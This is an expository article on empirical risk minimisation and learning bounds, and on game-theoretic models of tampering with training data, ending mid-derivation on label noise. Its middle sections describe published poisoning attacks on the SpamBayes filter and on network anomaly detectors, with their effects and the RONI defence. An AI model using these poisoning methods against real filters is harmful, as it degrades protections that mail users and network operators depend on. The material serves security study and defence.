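# Empirical risk minimisation and the tampering games set against it

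## The learner's problem without an adversary

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the principle behind most programs that learn to predict from data. The learner collects past cases with their correct answers, fixes a set of candidate rules, and keeps the rule with the smallest average error on those cases. Statistical learning theory, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis founded in the Soviet Union in the late 1960s, explains when the rule that did best on past cases will also predict well on new ones.

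That explanation assumes that nobody interferes with the data. Often somebody has a reason to do so. For example, a sender of junk mail profits when a filter errs. Researchers model this tampering as a game between a learner, who wants the error low, and an adversary, who changes data to raise it. They measure the harm against the problem without an adversary, which has an exact statement and a fairly complete solution.

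### Examples, loss and risk

An example is a pair (x, y) of an input x and a label y. In the running illustration in *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), the input is a papaya's colour and softness, and the label records whether the papaya tasted good. A hypothesis h is a rule that assigns a prediction h(x) to every possible input x. The hypothesis class H is the set of rules from which the learner chooses.

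A loss function ℓ assigns a number to each prediction to measure how wrong it is. The 0–1 loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Log loss suits hypotheses that output a probability p that the label is 1. It equals −ln p when the label is 1 and −ln(1 − p) when the label is 0. A forecast of p = 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11 if the label is 1 and about 2.30 if it is 0. At p = 0.99, the loss for a label of 0 rises to about 4.61. Log loss has no upper limit, so one confident mistake can outweigh many small ones. Practitioners still use it because it changes smoothly as they adjust a model's parameters, whereas finding the exact minimum of the 0–1 loss is computationally intractable in general, even for rules as simple as a straight dividing line.

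The learner cares about cases that have not happened yet. Suppose that examples come from a probability distribution D over pairs (x, y). The expected risk of a hypothesis is its average loss over that distribution:

R(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)].

With the 0–1 loss, the expected risk R(h) is the probability that h mislabels a fresh example. The learner wants a hypothesis in H with the lowest possible expected risk. The excess risk of a hypothesis is its expected risk minus the lowest expected risk in H.

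The learner cannot compute R(h), because nobody has told it what D is. All it has is a training sample of m examples. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, therefore replaces the expectation with an average over the sample, the empirical risk:

R̂(h) = (1/m) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ).

ERM chooses a hypothesis ĥ in H that minimises R̂. Vapnik (1999) points out in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* that two older statistical methods, least squares and maximum likelihood, are instances of ERM. Least squares uses the squared error as its loss, and maximum likelihood uses the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the data.

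If the learner fixes a hypothesis h before it sees any data, the expected value of the empirical risk R̂(h) is exactly the expected risk R(h), and R̂(h) converges to R(h) as m grows, by the law of large numbers. This reasoning does not cover ERM, because ERM uses the data to choose the hypothesis with the lowest empirical risk. If each of 1,000 hypotheses guesses labels by independent coin tosses, the chance that a particular one gets ten examples right is 1 in 1,024, but the chance that at least one does is about 62 per cent. In that case, ERM would select a hypothesis with an empirical risk of zero and an expected risk of one half.

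### A threshold on the unit interval

For example, let x be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and let the true label be 1 when x is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The hypothesis with threshold t predicts 1 when x is at least t. The learner chooses among eleven thresholds, t = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and counts mistakes with the 0–1 loss. Its training sample consists of ten inputs, 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on up to 0.95, with their correct labels, which are 0 for the first five and 1 for the last five.

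A threshold t errs exactly on the inputs between t and 0.5. Since x is uniform, the probability of landing there is the length of the gap, so the expected risk is R(t) = |t − 0.5|. The empirical risk is also |t − 0.5| for all eleven candidates, because each step of 0.1 away from the true boundary passes one more of the ten training inputs and adds one mistake. With t = 0.3, for example, the learner mislabels 0.35 and 0.45, so the empirical risk is 0.2, which is also the probability that a fresh input falls between 0.3 and 0.5. The empirical risk reaches its minimum of 0 at t = 0.5, so ERM returns the true boundary.

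The even spacing is artificial, since ten random inputs would rarely be spaced this evenly, but it makes the empirical risk exactly equal to the expected risk. Any later departure from 0.5 must therefore come from tampering rather than an unlucky draw.

### Overfitting and regularisation

ERM succeeds here partly because the eleven thresholds are a narrow class. Suppose the learner adds a candidate rule that memorises the sample. It returns the stored label for each of the ten training inputs and predicts 0 everywhere else. This rule also has an empirical risk of zero, so empirical risk does not distinguish it from the correct threshold. Its expected risk is 0.5, because it mislabels practically every input above the boundary. Statisticians call this failure overfitting. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give the same kind of example with papayas, and they note that a polynomial of high enough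 degree can represent the memorising rule, so the problem is not limited to contrived rules.

The no-free-lunch theorem implies that no learning algorithm can always avoid the trap without restricting the candidates. In Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's version, for any learning algorithm for two labels and any sample size m smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution for which a perfect rule exists but the algorithm has an expected risk of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The proof considers 2m inputs. A sample of m examples leaves at least half of them unseen, and every labelling of the unseen inputs is compatible with the sample, so whatever the algorithm predicts there, some labelling contradicts it. The learner therefore has to bring in outside knowledge, which it does through the choice of H.

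A small class can go wrong too, if every rule in it is poor. The expected risk of ĥ is the sum of the lowest risk in H, which measures how well the class suits the problem, and the excess risk, which tends to grow with the size of the class. Regularised ERM handles this trade-off without a hard limit on H. The learner minimises

R̂(h) + λΩ(h),

where Ω(h) is a penalty for complexity and λ ≥ 0 sets its weight. For a neural network the usual penalty is the sum of the squared parameters, known as weight decay. In the threshold example, a penalty of Ω(t) = t would express a preference for low thresholds, and the learner would minimise |t − 0.5| + λt. Any λ below 1 leaves the answer at 0.5. Any λ above 1 drives it to 0, and the data no longer matter.

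Vapnik derives weight decay from structural risk minimisation, in which the learner arranges hypotheses in nested classes of increasing size and weighs the gain in fit against the loss in reliability. He tested this on handwritten and printed digits from the US postal service, with 9,709 training examples and 2,007 test examples. A five-layer network trained by plain ERM misread 5.1 per cent of the test digits. The same network with a special form of weight decay misread 4.1 per cent, while people misread roughly 2.5 per cent. The difference between the two networks is about twenty digits, which is modest evidence by itself but in the direction the theory predicts.

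### How many examples are enough

The lucky coin-tosser shows that a guarantee for ERM has to rule out any hypothesis in the class H whose empirical risk is far from its expected risk. If the two risks are close for every hypothesis in H, the one ERM picks has expected risk close to the lowest in H. For a finite class and a loss between 0 and 1, the argument needs only two facts about probability.

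Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average can stray. If m independent quantities between 0 and 1 share the same expected value, the probability that their average differs from it by more than a is at most 2 exp(−2ma²). For one fixed hypothesis, the losses on the m training examples are such quantities, their average is R̂(h), and their expected value is R(h). Setting a = ε/2 gives

P(|R̂(h) − R(h)| > ε/2) ≤ 2 exp(−mε²/2).

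The union bound then extends this from one hypothesis to all of them. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the chance that any hypothesis in H strays by more than ε/2 is at most 2|H| exp(−mε²/2), where |H| is the number of hypotheses. The learner wants this chance to be no greater than some small δ. Solving for m yields

m ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2|H|/δ).

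Suppose the sample is that large and no hypothesis has strayed. Write h* for the hypothesis in H with the lowest expected risk. Then

R(ĥ) ≤ R̂(ĥ) + ε/2 ≤ R̂(h*) + ε/2 ≤ R(h*) + ε.

The first and last steps hold because the two risks are close, and the middle step holds because ĥ minimises the empirical risk. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk of ERM is at most ε.

For 1,000 hypotheses, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 200 × ln(40,000), or about 2,120 examples. This number grows only logarithmically with the number of hypotheses, so a class of a million needs about 3,500 examples. Reducing the excess risk from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the requirement by a hundred, to roughly 212,000. The bound also relies on the limited range of the loss. If losses range from a to b, the number of examples is multiplied by (b − a)², and for log loss without a cap the bound gives no guarantee.

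The requirement falls sharply in the realisable case, where some hypothesis in H makes no errors at all. (The agnostic case, just treated, makes no such assumption.) In the realisable case ERM always finds a hypothesis with an empirical risk of zero, and it can only go wrong if a bad hypothesis, one with an expected risk above ε, happens to label the whole sample correctly. A bad hypothesis gets one example right with probability at most 1 − ε, and m independent examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most exp(−εm). The union bound multiplies this by |H|, and the learner needs

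m ≥ (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ).

With the same numbers as before, that is 10 × ln(20,000), or about 100 examples. This is far fewer than 2,120 because a single mistake is enough to eliminate a hypothesis when a perfect one exists. When none does, the learner must count mistakes to tell an error rate of 30 per cent from one of 40 per cent, and the random fluctuation in the measured rates shrinks only in proportion to 1/√m.

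Thresholds show how loose the union bound can be. If the ten inputs are drawn at random instead of evenly spaced, the candidate t = 0.6 ties with the correct threshold when no input lands between 0.5 and 0.6, which happens with probability 0.9¹⁰, about 35 per cent. The candidate t = 0.4 ties with the same probability. The union bound adds the two and puts the chance of at least one tie at no more than 70 per cent. The exact figure is 59 per cent, because both gaps can be empty in the same sample and the sum counts that case twice. This overstatement increases as the class grows and its members become more alike.

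### PAC learning and VC dimension

Guarantees of this form, with one number for accuracy and another for confidence, go back to Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). Valiant asked which concepts a machine could learn from examples, without explicit programming, in a feasible number of steps. In his model, the learner can request random positive examples of the concept, drawn from an unknown distribution, and ask an oracle whether a given case belongs to the concept. A class of concepts is learnable if some algorithm produces, with high probability, a rule that never accepts a negative case and rejects only a small fraction of the positive ones. Valiant used a single parameter for both the probability and the fraction, and remarked that two would be more precise.

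Later authors took up that suggestion and gave the idea its present name, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. In current usage, a learner PAC-learns H if for every ε and δ there is a finite sample size that brings its excess risk to at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution. By the two bounds above, ERM PAC-learns every finite class. Valiant's definition was stricter in one respect, since it also required the algorithm to run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. A sample of 2,120 examples may contain enough information to identify a good hypothesis even though finding it would take impractically long. Valiant gave a reason to expect such cases, which is that if secure ciphers exist, some functions that are easy to compute cannot be learned in any feasible time.

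Most classes used in practice are infinite, including the thresholds when t can be any real number, so the count |H| is useless for them. Vapnik and Chervonenkis replaced it with what is now called the VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. For thresholds, d = 1, because a single input can receive either label, but of two inputs the smaller can never get label 1 while the larger gets 0. For linear rules in n dimensions, d = n + 1. In the bound Vapnik gives for the 0–1 loss, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in the class has an expected risk below its empirical risk plus √[(d(ln(2m/d) + 1) + ln(1/δ))/m]. For thresholds with 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 0.11. Vapnik also explains in the 1999 overview that ERM converges to the best hypothesis under every distribution if and only if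 d is finite.

### Independent draws and the same distribution

These results hold for any distribution, but they assume that the training examples are drawn independently and that they come from the same distribution as the data the hypothesis will be used on.

The derivation uses independence in Hoeffding's inequality and in the product (1 − ε)ᵐ. Without it, m no longer measures how much information the sample contains. If the sample of 2,120 examples consisted of 212 draws, each copied ten times, every hypothesis would have the same empirical risk as on the 212 distinct examples. The guarantee would then be an excess risk of about 0.32, not the 0.1 calculated from m = 2,120. Dependence also arises whenever somebody chooses the next example after looking at the earlier ones.

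The stationarity assumption requires training and use to share one distribution. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, calls it typical of machine learning and usually crucial for rigorous results. It is separate from independence, as an exercise in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David shows. In the exercise, the training inputs are independent but each comes from a different distribution, and some hypothesis in H labels all of them correctly. The realisable bound keeps the same form, but it now controls the risk under the average of the training distributions. Whether this guarantee carries over to future inputs depends on how closely they resemble that average.

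Under the 0–1 loss, a small change of distribution can increase risk only slightly. If no event's probability changes by more than τ between training and use, then no hypothesis's risk changes by more than τ, and an excess risk of ε in training becomes at most ε + 2τ in use. In the threshold example, suppose that the true boundary moves from 0.5 to 0.7 after training. The learner's threshold of 0.5 now errs on a fifth of all inputs, though it made no mistakes on the training sample, and nothing in that sample indicates the change. Such shifts can happen naturally, for reasons unrelated to the learner, but an adversary can cause them deliberately and choose the direction that increases the risk most.

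### Terms from game theory

So far only the learner has made a decision. The distribution D was unknown to the learner, but it did not depend on the learner's choice. An adversary reacts to that choice, and game theory provides the terms for situations where the result depends on several players' choices.

A strategy is a player's complete plan of action. The learner's strategy is a training algorithm, which fixes a hypothesis for every sample it might receive, and the adversary's is a rule for changing data. A payoff is the value of the outcome to one player. If the adversary's payoff is the learner's expected risk and the learner's payoff is the negative of that risk, the payoffs always sum to zero and the game is zero-sum. Many tampering games have this form. A game is no longer zero-sum if, for example, each change the adversary makes lowers its own payoff without raising the learner's.

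Consider a made-up zero-sum game. The learner can base its predictions on feature A or on feature B of the input, and the adversary has the means to corrupt one of the two. The learner's expected risk in each case is:

| | Adversary corrupts A | Adversary corrupts B |
|---|---|---|
| Learner relies on A | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Learner relies on B | 0.2 | 0.4 |

A cautious learner compares the worst entry in each row, 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B, and relies on B. This is the minimax choice, the one that minimises the maximum loss. The learner would do much better if the adversary had to act first and in the open. It could then answer corruption of A by relying on B, at a risk of 0.2, and corruption of B by relying on A, at a risk of 0.1. The adversary would therefore corrupt A, and the learner's risk would be 0.2 instead of 0.4, so either player gains 0.2 by moving second rather than first.

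A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. None of the table's four cells is an equilibrium, because in each cell one player would gain by switching. There is an equilibrium if the players can randomise. If the learner relies on A with probability 1/3 and on B with probability 2/3, its expected risk is 0.3 whichever feature the adversary corrupts. If the adversary corrupts each feature with probability 1/2, the expected risk is 0.3 whichever feature the learner uses. Neither player can improve on 0.3 by changing its strategy alone. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has such a value, and that with randomised strategies it doesn't matter which player announces its probabilities first.

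In many applications, one player has to go first. For example, a company releases a trained model, and an attacker then studies it. This is called a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. One player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, observes it and responds. The leader's loss from going first depends on what the follower can see. A learner that commits to the probabilities 1/3 and 2/3 keeps its risk at 0.3 as long as the adversary knows only the probabilities. If the adversary can also see which feature the random draw selected, randomising no longer protects the learner, and its best option is to rely on B, with a risk of 0.4.

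## The spam filter as a game between learner and adversary

The owner of a spam filter has to move first, by training it on past mail and putting it to work. Spammers then find out what gets through. Because most owners retrain their filters on new mail, spammers also write part of the next training sample. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) classified the attacks this allows, and *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) described them as a game. The 2010 paper starts from regularised ERM and its stationarity assumption, and treats the failure of that assumption under attack as the central problem of secure learning.

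### The exploratory and the causative game

The learner's strategy is a training procedure H, and the adversary's is a rule for setting the distribution of the data. (In this game the letter H stands for the procedure, not for the hypothesis class.) In the exploratory game the adversary cannot touch the training data, and play runs as follows:

1. The learner chooses H.
2. The adversary chooses a procedure Aₑ.
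3. The learner receives a training sample X from a fixed distribution Pₜ.
4. Training produces the hypothesis f = H(X).
5. The adversary's procedure produces the evaluation distribution Pₑ = Aₑ(X, f).
6. Fresh examples arrive from Pₑ, and the learner pays the sum of C(x, f(x), y) over them.

The cost function C depends on the input as well as the prediction and the true label, so it can penalise the same mistake more heavily on one message than on another.

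In the causative game, the adversary chooses a second procedure at move 2, Aₜ, which sets the distribution Pₜ of the training sample. Everything else stays the same. The adversary now influences the hypothesis as well as the data it is later applied to. This influence may range from complete control over a fraction of the training examples to a slight bias in how the data arise.

Now let D be the distribution of mail without tampering, and suppose that both of the adversary's procedures return D, whatever the sample and the hypothesis are. Let C be an ordinary loss function ℓ. The training sample and the fresh examples then come from the same distribution, and the expected cost per fresh example is

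E[C(x, f(x), y)] = E[ℓ(f(x), y)] = R(f).

When the adversary does nothing, the learner's expected loss is the expected risk. The learner then only has to find a procedure H that makes R(H(X)) small, and ERM does that with a known number of examples. ERM is the baseline because it is a good answer to this version of the game. An adversary that wants the learner's loss to be high, and is free to leave D unchanged, will change D only when doing so raises the loss. The learner's expected loss against an adversary that plays well is therefore never below its risk without tampering.

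In the threshold example, suppose an unlucky sample leads the learner to choose t = 0.6 when the true boundary is 0.5. The expected risk is 0.1, but an exploratory adversary that knows f can place the whole evaluation distribution between 0.5 and 0.6, so that the learner errs every time. With the ten evenly spaced inputs, however, ERM finds t = 0.5 and makes no errors on any evaluation distribution, as long as the labels stay truthful. A causative adversary can change this by adding two copies of the input 0.55, both falsely labelled 0, to the ten correct examples. The threshold 0.5 now makes two mistakes on the training sample and 0.6 makes only one, so ERM chooses 0.6. The adversary can then place the evaluation distribution between 0.5 and 0.6 as before.

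Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, argues that violations of stationarity would have similar effects on any learner that relies on it, not only ERM, and reports smaller effects on versions of ERM designed to be robust.

### A taxonomy of attacks

Barreno and colleagues classify attacks along three axes, each of which specifies something that the list of moves leaves open. Influence determines what each player can do. An attack is causative if the adversary chooses Aₜ and exploratory if it does not. The other two axes, security violation and specificity, shape the cost function. An integrity attack lets harmful inputs through, so the high costs fall on false negatives, such as spam in the inbox. An availability attack stops legitimate use, so they fall on false positives, such as real mail in the spam folder. Specificity ranges by degrees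 from targeted attacks, in which only a few inputs carry a high cost, to indiscriminate attacks, in which a broad range of inputs do.

There are spam attacks for each combination of influence and violation. In a causative integrity attack, a spammer who plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" can first send harmless messages that read "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that uses only individual words cannot distinguish the two, so if it trains on the harmless version as legitimate mail, it may let the pitch through. In a causative availability attack, the spammer fills spam with ordinary words until the filter blocks ordinary mail. Misspelling suspicious words and adding innocent ones are exploratory integrity attacks.

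Exploratory availability attacks on the learning component are rare. A spammer can forge a victim's address as the sender and flood the victim with bounced messages, but this hardly relies on the filter's errors. Barreno and colleagues suspect that an adversary without access to the training data has easier ways to disrupt a service.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a current reference for the names of attacks. In that taxonomy, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, use terms that correspond roughly to the older ones:

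| Axis | Terms in the 2010 game | Part of the game | Closest NIST terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | Causative or exploratory | Whether the adversary chooses Aₜ | Training-time attack (poisoning) or deployment-time attack (mainly evasion) |
| Security violation | Integrity or availability | Which errors are costly | Integrity violation or availability breakdown |
| Specificity | Targeted or indiscriminate | How many inputs carry the cost | Targeted poisoning or availability poisoning |

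The match is imperfect because NIST does not treat specificity as a separate axis. It defines availability poisoning as degrading a model on all inputs, and it counts targeted poisoning as an integrity violation. An attack that makes a filter block one legitimate message is thus an availability attack in the 2010 taxonomy but an integrity violation in NIST's. For evasion, "targeted" instead means that the adversary chooses which wrong label the model gives. NIST also uses the term "backdoor poisoning" for attacks that plant a pattern in the training data and later add it to an input, which requires both Aₜ and Aₑ.

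Another NIST category, privacy compromise, covers attacks that extract information about the training data or the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) had already added privacy to the Berkeley taxonomy. The paper discusses it separately because it is a different kind of violation, in which the adversary gains information whether or not the learner makes mistakes.

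### The attacks on SpamBayes

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley tested the causative game on SpamBayes, a free spam filter with over 700,000 downloads at the time. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, they attacked the filter's training data to make it block legitimate mail.

SpamBayes gives every word a score. If s is the share of spam messages in the training set that contain the word and g is the share of legitimate messages that contain it, the raw score is

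s / (s + g).

When a word's score is based on few messages, the filter moves it towards a default value. The filter then combines the most informative word scores in a new message into one number between 0 and 1. By default, it passes messages that score up to 0.15, marks those above 0.9 as spam, and labels the rest "unsure". Barreno and colleagues show that the word scores are a case of regularised ERM, with a logarithmic loss and a penalty that comes from the default value.

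Under this formula, a few messages can do a lot of damage. In an inbox of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, a word that occurs in ten legitimate messages and no spam has a raw score of 0. If the adversary sends 100 messages that contain the word, and the owner labels them as spam, s becomes 100/5,100 and the score rises to 0.91. The same attack on a word that occurs in 500 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages raises its score only from 0.33 to 0.37. Huang and colleagues point out that the adversary faces a trade-off, because the rare words whose scores change most are also the least likely to appear in future mail.

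Nelson and colleagues let the adversary write the body of a message but not its header, and they assumed that the owner trains on every attack message as spam. Adding a word to an attack message then never helps the filter, because it raises that word's spam score without changing the others, and a message's score never falls when the score of one of its words rises. The best indiscriminate attack therefore puts every possible word into every attack message. The researchers simulated this ideal attack and tried two practical versions, one with the 98,568 words of the Aspell English dictionary and one with the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of Usenet postings, which included slang and common misspellings.

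The mail came from a public collection of 92,189 messages, built around the archive of the energy company Enron for the 2005 Text Retrieval Conference. In a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, 101 attack messages were enough to make the filter useless with any of the three word lists. The tampering rate η, the fraction of training examples under the adversary's control, was thus about 1 per cent. Barreno and colleagues later gave exact figures for inboxes of about 1,000 messages at the same rate, which amounts to about ten attack messages. They show what the filter did with legitimate mail:

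| Attack | Passed | Marked unsure | Marked as spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Aspell dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

The 1 per cent figure makes the attack look subtler than it was, because the attack messages were very long. In the larger inbox, the 204 messages of the Usenet version contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, so about 86 per cent of the words in the training set came from the adversary. A limit on message length would have exposed the attack. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance but argue that the number of messages is the more visible sign.

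They also designed a focused attack, which tries to make the filter block one expected message. A contractor, for example, might want a customer to miss a rival's bid, and could send spam containing the rival's name, products and staff. In the later tests, the adversary again controlled 1 per cent of the training set. When it correctly guessed 30 per cent of the target's words, 30 per cent of the targets still passed the filter, compared with 5.8 per cent when it guessed half the words and none when it knew them all. These figures come from only 35 targets, but the drop is steep. It is less clear whether spammers used such methods. Nelson reproduces four real messages that resemble dictionary or focused attacks and advertise nothing, but their senders' purpose is unknown.

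### Defences and what they cost

Barreno and colleagues suggested regularisation as a defence in 2006, because a learner that relies more on prior knowledge gives the training data, and so the adversary, less influence. This works only if the prior knowledge is right. In the threshold example with the two false copies of 0.55, suppose the learner adds a penalty λt, which favours low thresholds. For any λ below 5/6 it still chooses 0.6, and for any λ above 5/6 it chooses 0, where its expected risk is 0.5. No value of λ makes a threshold of 0.5 the single best choice.

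The Berkeley group's main defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each new message before the filter trains on it. The learner trains one filter on a small set of messages and a second on the same set plus the new message, then compares their accuracy on a quiz set of messages with known labels. It repeats this with several sets and averages the changes in accuracy. It rejects the message if the average change, on either spam or legitimate mail, is more than three standard deviations below the median change for a calibration set of ordinary messages.

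RONI rejected every dictionary message in the experiments. It also rejected about 3 per cent of ordinary mail, and the share of legitimate messages that passed the filter fell from 97 to 95 per cent. The share of spam that the filter caught rose from 80 to 87 per cent. This surprised Barreno and colleagues, who suspect that training on some ordinary messages makes the filter less accurate. The main drawback was that training took about a hundred times as long in their unoptimised version. They add that RONI might reject new kinds of spam and so slow the filter's adaptation.

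RONI did much worse against the focused attack. It rejected 7 per cent of the attack messages when the adversary had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25 per cent when the adversary had guessed all of them. Even then, only 21 per cent of the targets passed the filter. RONI measures harm to average accuracy on the quiz set, but a focused attack harms one future message, which may resemble nothing in that set.

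RONI's success against dictionary attacks also depends on the order of moves. In the causative game, the adversary chooses Aₜ after the learner has chosen H. In the experiment, however, the dictionary messages were designed without taking RONI into account, which gave the learner the advantage of moving second. An adversary that knew the rule could look for messages whose individual effect stays just above the cut-off. Vassilev and colleagues ask researchers to test defences against evasion with adaptive attacks. Many of these defences failed against attacks designed specifically for them.

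### The repeated game and regret

When a filter retrains every week, the game repeats, and an adversary can exploit the repetition. Huang and colleagues describe an attack on a program that detects unusual traffic in a large computer network. The adversary adds spurious traffic along one route and increases it each week, until large volumes there look normal and the program misses a later flood of traffic meant to disable a service. Weekly increases of 5 or 15 per cent significantly raised the share of missed attacks within a few weeks. Increases of 1 or 2 per cent took many weeks to have the same effect but were harder to notice.

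Repetition can also help the learner if it stops trying to minimise expected risk, which is of little use when the adversary sets a new distribution every round. The learner can instead consult M experts, for example filters with different security designs, and try to do nearly as well as the best of them. In each of K rounds, the learner updates its rule for combining the experts' predictions, and the adversary chooses a distribution. An example is drawn from this distribution, the experts give their predictions, and the learner makes its own and incurs a loss. The learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the best single expert over all K rounds. The learner assumes nothing about how the examples are generated or how good the experts are.

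Suppose first that one expert never errs. The learner follows the majority of the experts that have not yet made a mistake. Whenever that majority is wrong, the learner discards at least half of the remaining experts, so with ten experts it errs at most three times, even if the adversary picks every example.

When every expert errs sometimes, the learner can reduce their influence gradually. Barreno and colleagues cite a 2006 textbook on such methods, *Prediction, Learning, and Games* by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi. In a standard method, each expert has the weight exp(−γL), where L is its total loss so far and γ is a small positive number. In each round the learner picks an expert at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and copies its prediction.

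The guarantee follows from bounding the sum of the weights from both sides. The sum starts at M. If all losses lie between 0 and 1 and the learner's expected loss in a round is p, the sum shrinks in that round to at most exp(−γp + γ²/8) times its previous value, by a lemma of Hoeffding's. After K rounds, with a total expected loss of P, the sum is at most M exp(−γP + Kγ²/8). It is also at least as large as the weight of the best expert, exp(−γB), where B is that expert's total loss. Taking logarithms gives

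P − B ≤ (ln M)/γ + γK/8.

With γ = √(8 ln M / K), the right-hand side equals √((K/2) ln M). For ten experts and 10,000 messages, the expected regret is at most about 107 mistakes, or roughly one per hundred messages. The regret per message tends to zero as K grows, because the bound increases only with the square root of K.

This result depends on the random choice, but it doesn't require independent draws or stationarity. For example, one expert might always answer "spam" and the other always "legitimate". An adversary that can foresee the learner's prediction can make the opposite label correct every time. The learner then errs in all K rounds, while the better expert errs in at most half of them. As in the game with features A and B, the adversary may know the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw.

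A learner with low regret can also have a high loss. If an attack defeats all ten filters, the learner does nearly as well as the best of them, which is still bad. The adversary's task is harder than before, though, because its attacks have to work against every filter, and the owner can add a new filter when one succeeds.

### Knowledge, costs and equilibrium

Adversaries with the same moves may differ in what they know. One may know the training sample and the hypothesis completely, while another knows only part of the sample or has to learn about the filter by sending test messages. Barreno and colleagues treat the adversary's knowledge as specific to each application. They assume that the adversary knows the training algorithm and prefer to overestimate its abilities, as is usual in computer security. NIST now calls an attack white-box if the adversary has full knowledge of the system,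 black-box if it has little or none, and gray-box in between. These labels can be hard to apply. Vassilev and colleagues classify the 2008 attack on spam filters as white-box, with an adversary that knows the training data and the model, but the Aspell version requires only a guess at the victim's language.

The adversary's costs are also an open question. Barreno and colleagues usually assume, for simplicity, that the game is zero-sum, and its basic form assigns no cost to tampering. Real spammers lose sales when they heavily disguise an advertisement. Dalvi and colleagues had included such costs in a 2004 model, which assigns a cost to each feature of a message that the adversary changes. Their filter adjusts its scores to account for the lowest-cost disguise. However, the model does not let the adversary respond to the adjusted filter, and if nobody disguises anything, that filter misclassifies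 some messages that the original would have classified correctly.

Since the learner moves first, a cautious learner would solve

min over H, max over (Aₜ, Aₑ), of E[C(x, f(x), y)].

The inner maximum is the adversarial risk of the procedure H, the expected loss when the adversary makes its most damaging permitted change. Barreno and colleagues do not solve this problem or ask whether the game has an equilibrium. Von Neumann's theorem does not apply, because both players choose from infinitely many procedures. Later work on prediction games gave conditions under which a Nash equilibrium exists.

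The maximum is informative only if something limits the adversary. If Aₜ may return any distribution, it can return one that labels examples by coin toss, and then no procedure H can learn anything from the sample. Michael Kearns and Ming Li had already imposed such a limit in their work on PAC learning by letting the adversary control only a fixed fraction of the training examples.

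## Tampering where chance picks the examples

Kearns and Li limit the adversary with a biased coin, tossed before each training example reaches the learner. With probability η, the adversary may change the example, regardless of what it is and how earlier tosses fell. Otherwise the learner receives an honest example, which is an input drawn from the distribution D with the label given by a fixed true rule c. The learner commits to its algorithm first. The adversary may know that algorithm, the rule c and every example so far, but not the examples still to come. After training, the learner faces untampered inputs, so its loss is the ordinary expected risk R(h).

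Diochnos calls such games noise and keeps the word "poisoning" for an adversary that chooses which examples to change. Because a coin selects the examples, the adversary cannot target the most informative ones, and those the coin does not select are still independent draws from D. The learner can keep its expected risk below 0.1 with anywhere from about 9 per cent of the examples to almost all of them open to tampering, depending on what the adversary may do to the selected examples.

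### Random label flips

In the mildest game, the adversary makes no decisions. It simply flips the label, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, of every example that chance gives it. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proposed this model, random classification noise, in 1988. It describes careless annotators better than deliberate attackers, but it shows how wrong labels affect ERM when nobody chooses which labels are wrong.

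The learner can only compare a hypothesis with the labels it receives. Let the disagreement rate of h be the probability that h differs from the label of a noisy example. This happens in two ways. Either h is wrong and the label is honest, which has probability (1 − η)R(h), or h is right and the label has flipped, which has probability η(1 − R(h)). The disagreement rate is the sum:

(1 − η)R(h) + η(1 − R(h)) = η + (1 − 2η)R(h).

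When η is below 1/2, the factor 1 − 2η is positive, so a hypothesis with a lower expected risk also has a lower disagreement rate. The noise therefore doesn't change the ranking of the hypotheses, and ERM on noisy data still targets the one with the lowest expected risk, even if every hypothesis in the class makes some errors.

In the threshold example with η = 0.2, the true threshold t = 0.5 disagrees with 20 per cent of the labels, t = 0.6 with 26 per cent and t = 0.7 with 32 per cent. The true threshold still has the lowest error, but its lead over t = 0.7 has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 12. At η = 0.4 the lead is only 4 points. At η = 1/2 the labels are purely random, so every hypothesis disagrees with half of them and the learner cannot learn anything from them.

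A smaller lead requires a larger sample. Suppose that H is finite and contains the true rule, and call a hypothesis bad if its expected risk is at least ε. The true rule has a disagreement rate of η, and every bad hypothesis has one of at least η + (1 − 2η)ε. If the sample estimates every rate to within half of that gap, no bad hypothesis can beat the true rule. The calculation with Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound then runs as it did for clean data, with ε(1 − 2η) in place of ε:

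m ≥ 2ε⁻²(1 − 2η_b)⁻² ln(2|H|/δ).

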